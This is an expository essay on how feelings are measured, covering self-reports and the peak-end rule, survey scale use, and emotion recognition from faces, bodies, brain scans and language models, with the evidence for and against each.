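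*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested how people remember discomfort by having 32 male students put their hands in cold water. In the short trial, each student kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then left it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about a degree but remained unpleasantly cold. The researchers varied the order of the trials. Each student then chose which one to repeat.

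Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long trial, although it contained all the discomfort of the short one plus another half-minute of it. Anyone trying to minimize pain would have chosen the short trial. During the trials, the students had turned a dial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by two points or more during the extra half-minute, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, 5 chose it. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 students chose the long trial.

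The proposed explanation is the peak-end rule, which holds that people remember an episode as roughly as bad as the average of its worst and final moments, and that its length hardly matters. In earlier research by Carol Varey and Kahneman, people judged how unpleasant someone else's experience had been, using discomfort ratings taken every five minutes. They thought 2, 5, 8 was much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, even though the second series contains more total discomfort (19 points against 15). This fits the rule, because the peak and end average 8 in the first series and only 6 in the second.

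Most of the students in the cold-water experiment knew which trial had lasted longer but didn't use that information when choosing between them. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. Someone could object that the students accepted half a minute of mild pain in exchange for a better memory, which might be sensible. The researchers answer that no student said this, and they doubt that anyone would have refused a dry towel after 60 seconds.

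Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in hospital patients who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. Shadmehr (2013) reports that the study included 154 colonoscopy patients and 133 patients undergoing lithotripsy, which breaks up hard deposits. The colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but duration had no significant effect on how bad patients thought the procedure had been, either immediately afterwards or a month later. The doctors and nurses, who had not seen the ratings, also judged each patient's discomfort by its worst and final moments. A sympathetic observer apparently summarizes an episode much as the patient does.

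In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) then tested whether doctors could improve patients' memory of a colonoscopy by changing its ending. In their randomized trial of 682 outpatients, doctors left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it in half of the patients, which was uncomfortable but not very painful.

| | Usual procedure | Gentler ending |
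|---|---|---|
| Pain in the final minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The difference in memory was small but clear, whereas the difference in return rates could easily have been due to chance. The latter became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and what the doctor found. Even then, the odds of returning could have been anywhere from 2% to 96% higher.

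Other results from the trial make the peak-end rule look less certain. Remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with average pain over the whole procedure (0.56) than with pain at its peak (0.44) or at the end (0.33). Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results from many such studies and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and later evaluations, about as strong as the one for the overall average. Duration had almost no effect. Somebody with an awful peak and a bad ending has usually had a bad time in between as well, so the two explanations are hard to separate. People may remember the average fairly well and give some extra weight to the peak and the end.

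Data from ordinary life show a similar pattern. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) prompted 1,889 people at random times, four or five times a day for four weeks, to answer a few questions about how they felt. This method, called experience sampling, produced 131,575 reports. At the end, participants also judged their wellbeing in retrospect. Peaks and ends disproportionately influenced these judgements, but the influence varied with the wording of the question, and the best or worst week mattered more than the best or worst moment. Scharbert and colleagues note that in earlier research the correlation between momentary and remembered wellbeing typically fell between 0.40 and 0.80. So the woman's 6 for the week partly reflects how the week felt, but if Friday went well, it may give Friday too much weight.

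Experience sampling largely avoids the problem, because the participant only has to say how she feels now and the researcher does the averaging. But it interrupts her repeatedly for a month, and people probably ignore more prompts when they are busy or upset. The Day Reconstruction Method, which Kahneman and others introduced in 2004, is less of a burden. Participants divide the previous day into episodes, such as the drive to work or dinner with a friend, note when each began and ended, and then rate how they felt during each.

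The times let the researcher account for duration, which memory leaves out. Say the woman spent eight hours at work, which she rated a 3 for how she felt, one hour at dinner with her sister, rated an 8, and three hours at home, rated a 4. The plain average of the three episodes is 5. Weighted by time, it is (8 × 3 + 1 × 8 + 3 × 4) ÷ 12, or about 3.7. She still has to remember yesterday, but recalling it one episode at a time leaves her less to summarize.

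Remembered feelings are useful even if they are inaccurate, because they can predict what people do next. In the colonoscopy trial, remembered pain predicted who would come back, but none of the measures of pain during the procedure significantly did. Of the patients who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst in a list of unpleasant experiences, 45% returned, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad. To learn how the woman's week felt, an assistant should ask her several times during the week, but her memory of the week may better predict whether she will go back to her desk on Monday.

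### Putting a feeling on a scale

Even someone who knows exactly how she feels has to choose a number when she answers a survey. Economists call the rule she uses to turn her feeling into a point on the scale a reporting function. Nobody can observe the feeling directly, but suppose wellbeing came in units from 0 to 100 and two sisters were both at 60. The first saves 10 for the best life she can imagine, which is 100 units, so she divides by 10 and answers 6. The second uses 10 for the best that anyone she knows ever reaches, which she puts at 75 units, so she divides by 7.5 and answers 8. The survey would record the second sister as much happier, even though they feel the same.

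Comparing each sister only with her own earlier answers helps, but not completely. If both gain 15 units, the woman goes from 6 to 7.5 and her sister from 8 to 10. The survey correctly shows that both are better off, but wrongly suggests that the sister gained more. The sister is now at the top of the scale, so her answers can't show any further improvement. A reporting function can also change over time. If the woman's new colleagues are very cheerful, she might raise her standard for a 10 and keep answering 6 even though she is happier.

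Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang (2019), two economists, raised a more general objection in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*. Survey answers come in an order, but the order says nothing about the distances between them. "Very happy" is more than "pretty happy", which is more than "not too happy", and researchers usually number the three as if the steps were equal. Any other increasing numbers would respect the order just as well. Here are two invented towns of ten people each:

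| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if numbered 0, 1, 2 | Average if numbered 0, 9, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Town B | 4 | 0 | 6 | 1.2 | 6.0 |

Town B ranks as happier under the first numbering and Town A under the second, although nobody has changed an answer. The ranking can flip because B has a larger share of people in the top category, while A has a larger share in the top two combined. If one town had the larger share in both, no numbering that kept the three answers in order could rank it lower.

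Bond and Lang argue that survey answers can't establish which of two groups is happier on average, because each answer covers a range of feelings and the survey doesn't show where in that range people are. Researchers often assume that happiness in each group follows a bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s. But suppose happiness rises faster and faster towards the top of the scale, so that a person at h on the bell curve has e^h units of it. The group's average is then e^(m + s²/2), which depends on the spread as well as the mean. A group with m = 0.5 and s = 1 has an average of about 2.72, while a group with m = 0.4 and s = 1.2 has a higher average, about 3.06, despite its lower m. The stretched scale fits the survey answers exactly as well as the original. A larger gap between the means needs a stronger stretch to reverse the order, and if the group with the higher mean also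 has the wider spread, the bottom of the scale has to be stretched instead. Bond and Lang reversed the standard results in nine well-known areas of happiness research, using transformations of the scale that they considered plausible.

Defenders of happiness research mostly accept the mathematics but question how much it matters. Some reversals occur only if people use the scale very strangely, for instance if moving from 9 to 10 takes many times as much extra happiness as moving from 4 to 5. Researchers can also compare medians, because stretching the scale doesn't change who is in the middle of a group as long as it keeps people in the same order. But a median doesn't show how badly off the people at the bottom are, and they may matter most.

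Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer's *Happy Times* (2023) proposes using the time people take to answer as a clue to where their feelings lie within the category they choose. People answer more slowly when their feelings are close to the border between two categories than when they are well inside one. The paper's online experiment contradicted the usual assumptions in some cases but broadly supported the conclusions researchers had drawn from them.

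None of these replies helps with the two sisters, because they all assume that people share a reporting function. Bond and Lang tested for a shared one and consistently rejected it. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2023) try to measure the differences by adding calibration questions, which ought to have the same answer for everybody. If the woman rates the darkness of a grey square as 6 out of 10 and her sister rates the same square as 8, the sister's high happiness rating looks like a habit of choosing high numbers, and the researcher can correct for it. In a sample of about 3,350 online workers, Benjamin's group found large differences in scale use that were related to characteristics such as age or education. Correcting for them changed the results of some standard analyses and left others much the same.

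The correction works only if people who give high ratings to one thing also give high ratings to another. This assumption seems reasonable for a general habit of avoiding or favouring the ends of a scale. It is less obviously true of someone who rates grey squares like everyone else but was brought up to think that complaining is rude.

### Deciding what to tell the listener

The woman who wrote "I'm fine, just tired" may well have known she was sad. People leave things out from politeness, pride or fear of the consequences. A patient may hide suicidal thoughts to stay out of hospital. An employee may hold back in a staff survey because she wonders who can see her name. These omissions aren't failures of introspection or memory, and a better scale wouldn't fix them.

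People might be more open about their feelings with a machine, since there is nobody to feel embarrassed in front of. Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014) tested this idea in *It's Only a Computer* by having participants talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. Some believed that it was fully automated and others that a person was operating it. Those who believed it was automated said they were less afraid of disclosing things, and they showed more sadness during the interview. This suggests that what people reveal depends on their beliefs about the listener as well as on how it behaves.

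It's hard to tell whether people who disclose more are also more truthful, because there is usually nothing to check their answers against. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* (2008), Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau asked university graduates about embarrassing parts of their academic record and checked the answers against the university's files. Graduates admitted more and answered more accurately on a web form than to a human interviewer on the telephone, with an automated telephone system falling in between. A bad month is harder to verify than a failed course, but people probably keep quiet about both for similar reasons.

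In *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot* (2018), Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner found that people got the same benefits from talking about their emotions whether they thought their partner was a chatbot or a person. The advantage of machines is therefore mainly that people fear being judged by them less, and this advantage is fragile. All three experiments are older than the assistants people use now, which may keep a record of past conversations. A woman who wonders whether the company stores her messages, or who is typing on her employer's laptop, has reason to worry that a person will read them.

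### Why reports remain the reference standard

Although self-reports can go wrong in many ways, researchers still score everything else against them, mainly because they have nothing to put in their place. Somebody had to ask people whether they were sad before anyone could find out that a certain expression or pattern of brain activity goes with sadness. Whether a well-tested measure of the body could ever be trusted over the person's own report is a separate dispute. Schwitzgebel trusts his wife when she sees anger in his face and he denies it, but she presumably learned to read his face over years in which he often admitted to being angry.

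The numbers people give when they rate their own feelings help predict what happens to them later. In *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022) followed tens of thousands of randomly chosen people in Germany, Britain and Australia, with roughly 700,000 observations over several decades. The lower people rated their satisfaction, the more likely they were to later move out of their neighbourhood, leave their partner, quit their job or go to hospital. A single rating predicted better than a whole set of economic and social facts about the person combined.

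The relationship was also close to a straight line. Each step down the scale, whether from 9 to 8 or from 4 to 3, went with a similar rise in the chance of leaving. This is evidence against the more extreme stretches of the scale that Bond and Lang's argument allows, but it doesn't rule them out, because nobody knows whether the urge to leave rises evenly with misery. If people put up with a lot and then leave suddenly, a straight line would mean that they use the scale unevenly in a way that happens to compensate. Kaiser and Oswald find it puzzling that people can use a scale that has no real units.

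Prediction also can't reveal an error that everyone makes. If politeness led every person in a survey to answer one point too high, the low scorers would still be the first to quit, and the answers would predict quitting just as well. Someone who has privately decided to leave her job may also rate it lower partly because of that decision. Kaiser and Oswald do establish that the answers contain much information about people's lives that income, age and marital status don't capture. For the assistant, a fall in the woman's answers from 7 to 4 deserves attention even if nobody can say how her 4 compares with her sister's.

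### People who cannot report

Babies cannot rate their pain with a number, and neither can many people with advanced dementia or patients on a ventilator. The International Association for the Study of Pain states in its definition of pain that being unable to communicate does not rule out feeling it. Into the 1980s, many newborns had surgery with little or no anaesthetic, partly because doctors doubted that infants felt pain as adults do, and the infants could not report their pain.

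Nurses now use checklists of behaviour, such as FLACC, which gives a young child 0, 1 or 2 points each for face, legs, activity, crying, and how hard the child is to console. The total runs from 0 to 10, like an adult's pain rating, but it comes from an observer. Its designers could not check it against what the children said, so they looked at whether different observers agreed and whether scores fell after a painkiller. Both are good signs, but a sedative might quieten a child without relieving the pain, and a frightened child can score high without being in pain.

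Relatives and doctors can also say how they think a silent patient feels, but they may be far off. People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many communicate only by moving their eyes. Most healthy people would probably guess that such a life is wretched. In *A Survey on Self-Assessed Well-Being in a Cohort of Chronic Locked-In Syndrome Patients*, Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues (2011) asked members of a French patients' association about their well-being. Of the 65 whose answers they could use, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. Many of those invited never replied, and they may well have been worse off. But the 47 could correct others' assumptions about them only because somebody had worked out a way to ask.

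## What faces, voices, bodies and brains reveal

If the woman with the resignation letter had called the assistant on video instead of typing, it would have had her face and voice to go on as well as her words. A watch could measure her pulse, and a hospital scanner could measure her brain activity. Researchers and companies have built systems that estimate feelings from all of these signals, hoping to help people who cannot report their feelings and perhaps to notice sadness in someone who says she is fine.

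### How an emotion recogniser is built

To build an emotion recogniser, developers label recordings, such as several thousand short video clips of faces, with emotions such as "angry" or "sad". They train a classifier, a program that turns each clip into numbers and adjusts its settings until its answers match the labels as often as possible. For a new clip, the classifier outputs a score for every label, perhaps 0.7 for "angry" and 0.1 for "sad". At best, the 0.7 means that about 70% of clips like this one were labelled "angry", so it does not measure how angry the person is.

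Many emotion-recognition programs describe the face before naming an emotion, using the Facial Action Coding System, which divides facial movement into numbered units, such as lowering the brows (unit 4) or pulling up the corners of the lips (unit 12). *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that software agrees with expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit photographs of posed faces. In a 2017 competition with less controlled pictures, accuracy fell below 83%. These figures measure only how well software identifies facial movements, and a program could identify every movement correctly without indicating how the person felt.

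What a classifier learns about feelings from recordings of people depends on who labels the recordings. Having onlookers label how each person seems to feel takes less work, because nobody has to find the people in the recordings and ask them. But a classifier trained on those labels learns to predict how people seem to others. To learn to predict what people report feeling, it needs labels from the people in the recordings.

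A classifier's agreement with onlookers can differ a lot from its agreement with the people it judges. Suppose 1,000 people smile politely on camera. When researchers ask them afterwards, 600 say they felt low and 400 say they felt happy, but onlookers label 900 of the clips "happy". A classifier that answers "happy" every time agrees with the onlookers on 90% of the clips, which its makers could truthfully advertise as its accuracy, but it agrees with the people themselves on only 40%.

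Even when people label their own feelings, they have to use the categories they are given. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* describes how researchers usually choose categories such as anger and fear in advance, then pick films or music that separate them as clearly as possible. A classifier could learn to sort the resulting recordings even if people's feelings don't normally fall into those groups. If the woman is sad about her colleagues and relieved to be leaving, a recogniser with six labels will probably miss one of those feelings.

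### What a scowl is evidence of

Companies that sell emotion-recognition software have often assumed that each emotion has its own facial expression. Microsoft, for example, offered software that it said could detect anger, contempt and six other states from video, and announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature. Barrett and colleagues tested the assumption against the published evidence on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

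An analysis by Duran and Fernández-Dols (2018) combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants. People made the expected facial expression in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The correlation between the strength of the expression and a measure of the emotion was 0.31. People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but in most emotional episodes they don't make the expected expression.

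In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett says people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* puts the rate at about 35% in urban cultures, but this figure also counts people who make only some of the movements of a scowl.

A recogniser also needs data on how often people scowl when they aren't angry, as they do when concentrating. Most studies never report this rate. The evidence that smiles reveal happiness is weak. In one study, only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters produced a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the lips, and in another only 25 of 119 did. Many psychologists have regarded this smile as a sign of real happiness, but whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted it better than how happy he said he was.

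Bayes' rule gives the probability that a scowling person is angry. Suppose people are angry in 5% of the moments a camera records, and scowl in 25% of those moments and 10% of the others. The 5% and 10% are invented. In 2,000 moments, people would be angry in 100 and scowl in 25 of those. They would also scowl in 190 of the other 1,900. So only 25 of the 215 scowls, or about 12%, would come from an angry person. The absence of a scowl is even weaker evidence, lowering the chance of anger only from 5% to about 4%.

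| Moments when people are angry | Scowling when angry | Scowling when not angry | Chance that a scowl means anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 35% | 10% | 16% |
| 5% | 25% | 2% | 40% |
| 50% | 25% | 10% | 71% |

The results barely change with the choice between Barrett's two figures for anger, but they change a great deal with the unreported rate. The last row might describe people who have just heard an insult. Their scowl is the same as in the first row, and nearly all of the difference between the two rows comes from knowing what happened.

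Defenders of basic emotions, who believe that evolution gave certain emotions a typical expression, have several replies. Barrett and colleagues quote two of them, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, as denying that any set of facial movements matches an emotion one to one. On this view, anger has a typical face, but people suppress it, exaggerate it or follow their culture's rules about when to show it. Laboratory studies may also evoke feelings too weak to show, since reading in a study that your cousin has died is very different from actually losing a cousin. Keltner and others now propose more than 20 expressions, many involving the voice and body as well as the face.

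Barrett and colleagues answer that studies outside the laboratory give similar results, and that there is far less research on the newer expressions. They think the variation is part of emotion itself, because a scowl helps in some angry situations and a smile or a blank stare in others. If the variation is instead noise on top of a common signal, more data and better cameras could produce one recogniser that works on nearly everybody. If Barrett and colleagues are right, a recogniser will need information about the person and the situation.

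Later studies partly support both sides. In 2021, Alan Cowen and colleagues used software to analyse about six million videos from 144 countries and found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world. But the software was trained on onlookers' labels, and nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) used self-reports as well as 45,231 videos of people reacting to short films in North America, Europe and Japan. It identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that varied with what people said they felt. This is probably the best evidence that faces carry more information than six stereotypes suggest. But a pattern found across 45,000 videos may still be too weak to show how one woman feels during one call.

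*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific facial expressions, and the actors did not show anger consistently. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence that the Hadza of northern Tanzania read emotions from faces as a universal code would predict. Barrett and colleagues add that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see a threat or anger in the wide-eyed gasp that Westerners see as fear. The Hadza and Trobriand findings concern how people read faces, and nobody had yet measured how people in such remote cultures move their faces when they feel something.

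### Heartbeats, watches and voices

People can control their faces better than their pulse, so the body might seem a more reliable guide to emotion. In *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) combined 202 laboratory studies of the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat, breathing and sweating, to look for a "fingerprint" of each of five emotions, a bodily pattern regular enough to identify it. The data on anger came from 11,820 participants, and the data on disgust, the least studied of the five, came from 2,651.

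About 59% of the measures rose during emotion, but the pattern did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Reactions also varied considerably within each emotion, and differences in method, such as using films or imagined scenes, explained little of this variation. Siegel and colleagues then trained a classifier on the combined results. It detected anger fairly well, but it mistook other emotions for anger almost as often. When a program grouped the results without labels, the groups hardly matched the emotions.

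More than half of the classifier's input values were missing, so the researchers had to estimate them. They also used averages from whole studies, which would hide a fingerprint that was consistent within each person but differed between people. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* looked for such personal patterns by asking people how they felt whenever their heart activity changed while they were sitting still. Some patterns recurred within a person, but people differed in how many patterns they had, what those patterns were, and which emotion words went with them. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* is more encouraging for the fingerprint idea, since it found bodily states that clustered in some emotional film clips more than others. But its participants, who were healthy older adults, all saw the clips in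 the same order, so tiredness or the sequence might explain part of the result.

Consumer watches are a harder test of the idea because they measure people in ordinary life. Björn Siepe, Eiko Fried and colleagues (2025) compared readings from Garmin watches with reports that 781 students in the Netherlands gave several times a day for three months. For most students, the watch's stress score had almost no relation to how stressed they said they were, though its sleep readings matched their reports better. Such stress scores are based on heart activity, and the heart also speeds up when somebody is excited or has had a lot of coffee.

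Voices have given better results. Alexa Mazur and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked for the company Kintsugi, tested its software on at least 25 seconds of speech from each of 4,456 people. The goal was to identify those who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, which suggests at least moderate depression. The software flagged 71% of them and correctly cleared 74% of the rest. That is much better than guessing, but in a group where one person in ten scored that high, only about 23% of the people it flagged would have done so. The PHQ-9 also covers two weeks of symptoms, not how somebody feels while speaking.

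Many other tests of emotion recognition from voices use onlookers' labels. EmoNet-Voice, a 2025 benchmark covering 40 emotions, uses computer-generated speech labelled by psychology experts, so a model could get a perfect score even though nobody felt the emotions it identified. Much of the test material for multimodal models, which take in pictures, sound and words together, consists of acted scenes or clips that onlookers labelled. A high score may therefore not mean that these models can tell how a real user feels.

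### How well people do over video

A machine can be useful without being perfect, and people reading the same signals also make mistakes. Heimann, Petereit and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy for pain persists across live two-way video interactions*, gave students electric shocks to the hand at 20 strengths, from barely noticeable to extremely painful for that person. Another student watched over video, and both students rated the pain from 0 to 100. With 31 observers, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.65 on a live call and 0.64 on a recording. Observers felt closer to the other student on the live call but were no more accurate.

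On average, the observers' ratings were within about two points of the other student's. But the errors had a standard deviation of about 16 points, so overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out. The observers also had an unusual advantage, because they had taken the same series of shocks earlier in the session. A stranger who sees somebody wince on a call doesn't know what caused it or how bad it could get.

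Rum, Genzer and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy and Interest Towards an Autistic Person*, used a method much like the one in Zaki's study, but with an autistic speaker. In a clip lasting less than two minutes, a 35-year-old man talked about a relationship that had ended and his fear that he might never have another. He then rated how he had felt from moment to moment. Students also rated his feelings, and the correlation between their ratings and his averaged 0.62 among those who didn't know he was autistic and 0.69 among those who first heard him say so. Working adults showed a similar gap (0.57 against 0.66), though on its own it could be due to chance.

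One short clip can't show how well people read autistic speakers in general. Rum and colleagues cite research by Cheang and others in which observers tracked autistic narrators less accurately than non-autistic ones. A recogniser trained mainly on non-autistic faces and voices may well be less accurate with autistic speakers too, and a user has no reason to mention her diagnosis to it. To find out whether a machine does better than people, researchers would have to give both the same recordings and compare their answers with the speaker's own ratings. Observers in Zaki's study averaged only 0.47, probably in part because some stories are much harder to follow than others.

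### A brain signature of pain

Emotions have been hard to locate in the brain. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* notes that the amygdala takes part in fear and the insula in disgust, but that people can have either emotion without the region that supposedly produces it. The paper therefore looks for patterns of activity spread across many regions. Barrett and colleagues object that such patterns change from one study to the next.

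Researchers have had more success with physical pain. In *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (2013), Tor Wager and colleagues scanned 114 healthy people in four studies. They used data from 20 of them to develop a signature of pain, calculated as a weighted sum of activity across small regions of the brain. In 33 new people, the signature correctly classified 93% of the painful heat cases and 93% of the harmless warmth cases. In another 21 people, an opioid painkiller weakened the signature.

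The remaining 40 participants had recently been through an unwanted break-up. They felt painful heat and also looked at photographs of their former partners. When the researchers compared two scans of the same person, the signature picked out the physical pain 95% of the time. With a single cut-off for everyone, which is closer to the situation of a doctor with one scan of one patient, sensitivity fell to 85% and specificity to 73%.

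Xiaochun Han and colleagues (2022) later found the same weakness when they examined the signature in 295 people from eight studies. It followed the rise and fall of one person's pain very well (an effect size of 1.45 standard deviations) but was much worse at distinguishing which of two people was in more pain (0.49). Like Observer A in the invented example of the woman's video, the signature tracks changes better than levels.

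### When the scan and the patient disagree

In 2016, Tim Salomons and colleagues scanned the brains of two people with congenital insensitivity to pain while applying stimuli that would hurt almost anyone else. The patients felt no pain but showed normal activity in the "pain matrix", a group of brain regions that many researchers had treated as the mark of pain. The sensible conclusion was that these regions also respond to touch that is sudden or hard to ignore, not that the patients were in pain without knowing it.

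The scan lost because, like other measures of feeling, it got its authority from people's reports. But the history of the thermometer suggests that an instrument calibrated on reports can eventually correct them. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes how people first trusted thermometers because they roughly agreed with sensations of hot and cold. People later trusted thermometers over those sensations because thermometers agreed with one another and helped to reveal regular laws. We now believe the thermometer when a person coming in from the snow finds a cool room hot.

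A pain scan could correct some reports in a similar way. If a patient's finger slips and he marks 2 instead of 7, a brain signature that researchers derived from thousands of ratings may be more accurate than his mark, because slips like his average out. But if patients generally understate their pain in front of doctors, the signature will understate it too, because averaging doesn't remove errors that most people share.

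Placebo results are harder to interpret. Matthias Zunhammer and colleagues (2018) combined brain scans of 603 people from 20 placebo studies. Placebo treatment lowered pain ratings by about two-thirds of a standard deviation but lowered the signature by less than a tenth. The participants may have reported relief they didn't feel out of politeness, or the relief may have been real and come from brain processes that the signature leaves out. The scans can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because their accuracy is in doubt. Other evidence could help, such as whether people who report relief also use a sore arm more freely or ask for fewer painkillers.

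If a patient's report of pain, their behaviour and several independent brain measures all disagreed with one another, it might be impossible to tell whether the patient was in pain. But if everything except the report agreed, and the patient had a reason to mislead, it would be reasonable to doubt the report. Pain science cannot yet support that judgement, particularly for chronic pain, which may differ from a few seconds of heat on a healthy volunteer's arm. A task force of the International Association for the Study of Pain concluded in 2017 that doctors and courts should not use brain scans as a lie detector for chronic pain.

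### The EU's ban at work and in education

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines interpret these exceptions narrowly, so an employer cannot use the safety exception to protect goods from theft, or the medical one to monitor staff for burnout.

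The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and heartbeats. The guidelines count how a person types as biometric data, but not what she writes. If the woman's employer had provided the assistant, the ban would prohibit it from inferring her sadness from her face on a call or the rhythm of her typing, but not from the sentence "I'm fine, just tired". The Act also treats pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions, so the ban does not cover systems that warn a tired pilot.

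The Act's preamble gives a scientific reason for the ban. It says that emotional expression varies across cultures and situations and even within one person, and it lists the same three shortcomings as Barrett and colleagues: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. These shortcomings apply equally to recognisers in shops, yet the Act lets shops use them on customers, subject to rules for high-risk systems. The preamble's other reason, the imbalance of power at work and in education, explains the difference better. Employees and pupils often cannot refuse, and a wrong reading could lead to a lost job or a lower grade. More accurate recognisers would weaken the scientific objection but give an employee who wants to hide her unhappiness even more reason to object.

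## What language models infer from words and from life circumstances

A text-based assistant can judge how a person feels only from what she types and what it knows about her circumstances, without her face, voice or pulse to go on. Several recent studies have found that language models infer feelings from such material as well as people do, or better. But the tasks varied widely, so a high score means something different on each.

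| Task | What counts as correct | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from an emotional intelligence test | The test's answer key | The model knows which feelings usually go with which situations |
| Estimating how a particular person felt from her words | That person's own ratings or labels | The model can work out what she would report from what she said or wrote |
| Predicting life satisfaction from facts about someone's life | The number that person gave in a survey | The model knows how circumstances and satisfaction go together |

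### Tests with an answer key

Many emotional intelligence tests describe a situation and ask what the person in it probably feels, or what would help. In an invented example, Tom has revised for months and the university cancels his exam the day before. Is he most likely to feel frustrated, guilty or proud? Tom is fictional, so the test's designers can't ask him. They choose the right answer by applying a theory of emotion or consulting experts.

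Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five emotional intelligence tests to six models, including ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people. The human score comes from the tests' original validation studies, so people and models did not take the tests under the same conditions, and the models may have seen some of the questions in training. But ChatGPT-4 also wrote new questions for each test, and 467 people who took the old and new versions found them about equally hard. ChatGPT-4 could hardly have written such questions if it had only memorised the published answers.

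*Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) reports a similar gap. GPT-4o scored 80% on a test of emotional understanding, while 118 psychology students in Sydney had averaged 71%. GPT-4o and two other models also got full marks on stories about white lies, double bluffs and misunderstandings, but the best human group they were compared with was a class-sized sample of British eight-year-olds. The models' scores varied much more when they had to name emotions from pictures. GPT-4o averaged 83% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while students in Milan averaged 67%.

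Developers have since replaced all these models, and newer ones probably score at least as well. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can predict how people typically feel in a given situation, for example that someone who loses a promotion is usually disappointed. If the woman with the resignation letter is privately relieved, that prediction will mislead the assistant.

### Estimating what a particular person felt

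Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *Reading between the lines*, tested models on empathic accuracy, or how accurately they infer real people's feelings. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini read transcripts of videos in which people told emotional stories from their own lives. The 127 students in the study either read the same transcripts or watched the videos, where they could also see the narrator's face and hear their tone of voice. The models' estimates of both positive and negative emotions were at least as accurate as the students'.

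This fits Zaki and colleagues' earlier finding that observers learn most from a narrator's words. Oded and colleagues suggest that people may not make full use of those words. Anat Perry, a member of Oded's team, has objected to machine empathy, but never on the grounds that machines misread people.

The result applies less to a message like "I'm fine, just tired". A narrator who agrees to tell an emotional story describes the events, the people involved and usually her reaction to them, so the transcript contains plenty of evidence about how she felt. Matching the students is also a modest standard, because observers in such studies misread some clips badly.

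Social media posts are closer to what an assistant usually sees. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 posts from 123 Americans, who labelled their own posts by choosing from 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six other people labelled each post, three who shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three who differed in at least two of these. Five models from 2023 or 2024 also labelled the posts. The researchers combined the labels within each group by majority vote.

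They scored each label by precision, the share of the annotators' choices that the author had also made, and recall, the share of the author's choices that the annotators also made. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low if either is low. The figures below are averages over all the labels, so the last column can't be calculated exactly from the other two.

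| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| People like the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models did better than people like the author only in recall. They found about half of the emotions that authors reported, while people found less than a third. But the author had not chosen most of the emotions the models named, and the models were no better than people in this respect. For sadness and grief, people who resembled the author did as well as the models or better. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made hardly any difference.

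Everyone did well when a post stated the emotion outright, with words like "happy" or "thank you", and badly when it didn't. One author introduced a pet dove by name, with a smiley, and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism, none of which the text mentions. Replies taken from the middle of a Reddit discussion were also hard to judge. Some authors labelled their posts neutral although the language sounded emotional, so a model that relies on emotional wording will sometimes infer feelings that the author doesn't report.

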